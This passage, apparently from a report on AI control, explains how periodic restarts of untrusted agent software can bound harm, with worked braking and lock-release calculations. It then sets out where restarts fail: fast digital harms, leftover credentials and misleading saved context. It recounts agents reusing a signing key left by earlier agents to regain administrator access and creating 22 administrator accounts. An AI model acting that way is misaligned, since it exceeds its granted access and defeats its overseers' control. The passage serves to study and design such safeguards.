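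The calculation applies the simplex switching rule over a longer horizon. If the untrusted software runs for *T* seconds and a restart takes *r* seconds, every state the system could reach within *T* + *r* seconds must be safe, and every state it could be in at the end of that period must be recoverable.

Suppose the car is 120 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, a restart takes one second, and the car accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout in the worst case. If the agent has control for 1.5 seconds before the restart, the car travels 56.25 metres and reaches 25 m/s by the end of the restart. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes 62.5 metres, so the car stops 1.25 metres short of the wall. If the car starts 60 metres from the wall instead, even the restart alone could leave too little room to brake, so the trusted code has to keep control and brake.

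Restarts reduce the agent's working time. In this example, the agent has control for at most 1.5 seconds per second of restarting, not counting the period when only trusted code runs. The method suits systems that change slowly relative to the restart time. A warehouse, for example, warms up slowly, so its cooling controller can restart often without putting the goods at risk.

The method would work for the lock in the migration. If a restart takes one minute and releasing the lock takes another, the agent can run for eight minutes at a time. Even if it sets the lock immediately and then does nothing, the trusted code will release it by the tenth minute. The agent's work has to finish within those eight minutes or withstand being interrupted.

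Other digital harms happen too quickly for any practical restart schedule to prevent. For example, an agent can publish a password within a second of starting. A restart also cleans only the computer that restarts. The agent's files, accounts and messages on other systems remain, and a misleading note in its saved context may remain too.

On July 19, agents based on a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents had no memory of the earlier attack. To get the protection that a restart gives a drone, a company would also have to replace every credential the agent could have seen and check or rebuild every shared system it could have changed. OpenAI's staff did much of this by hand on July 20, when they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and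 began to rebuild the compromised cluster.
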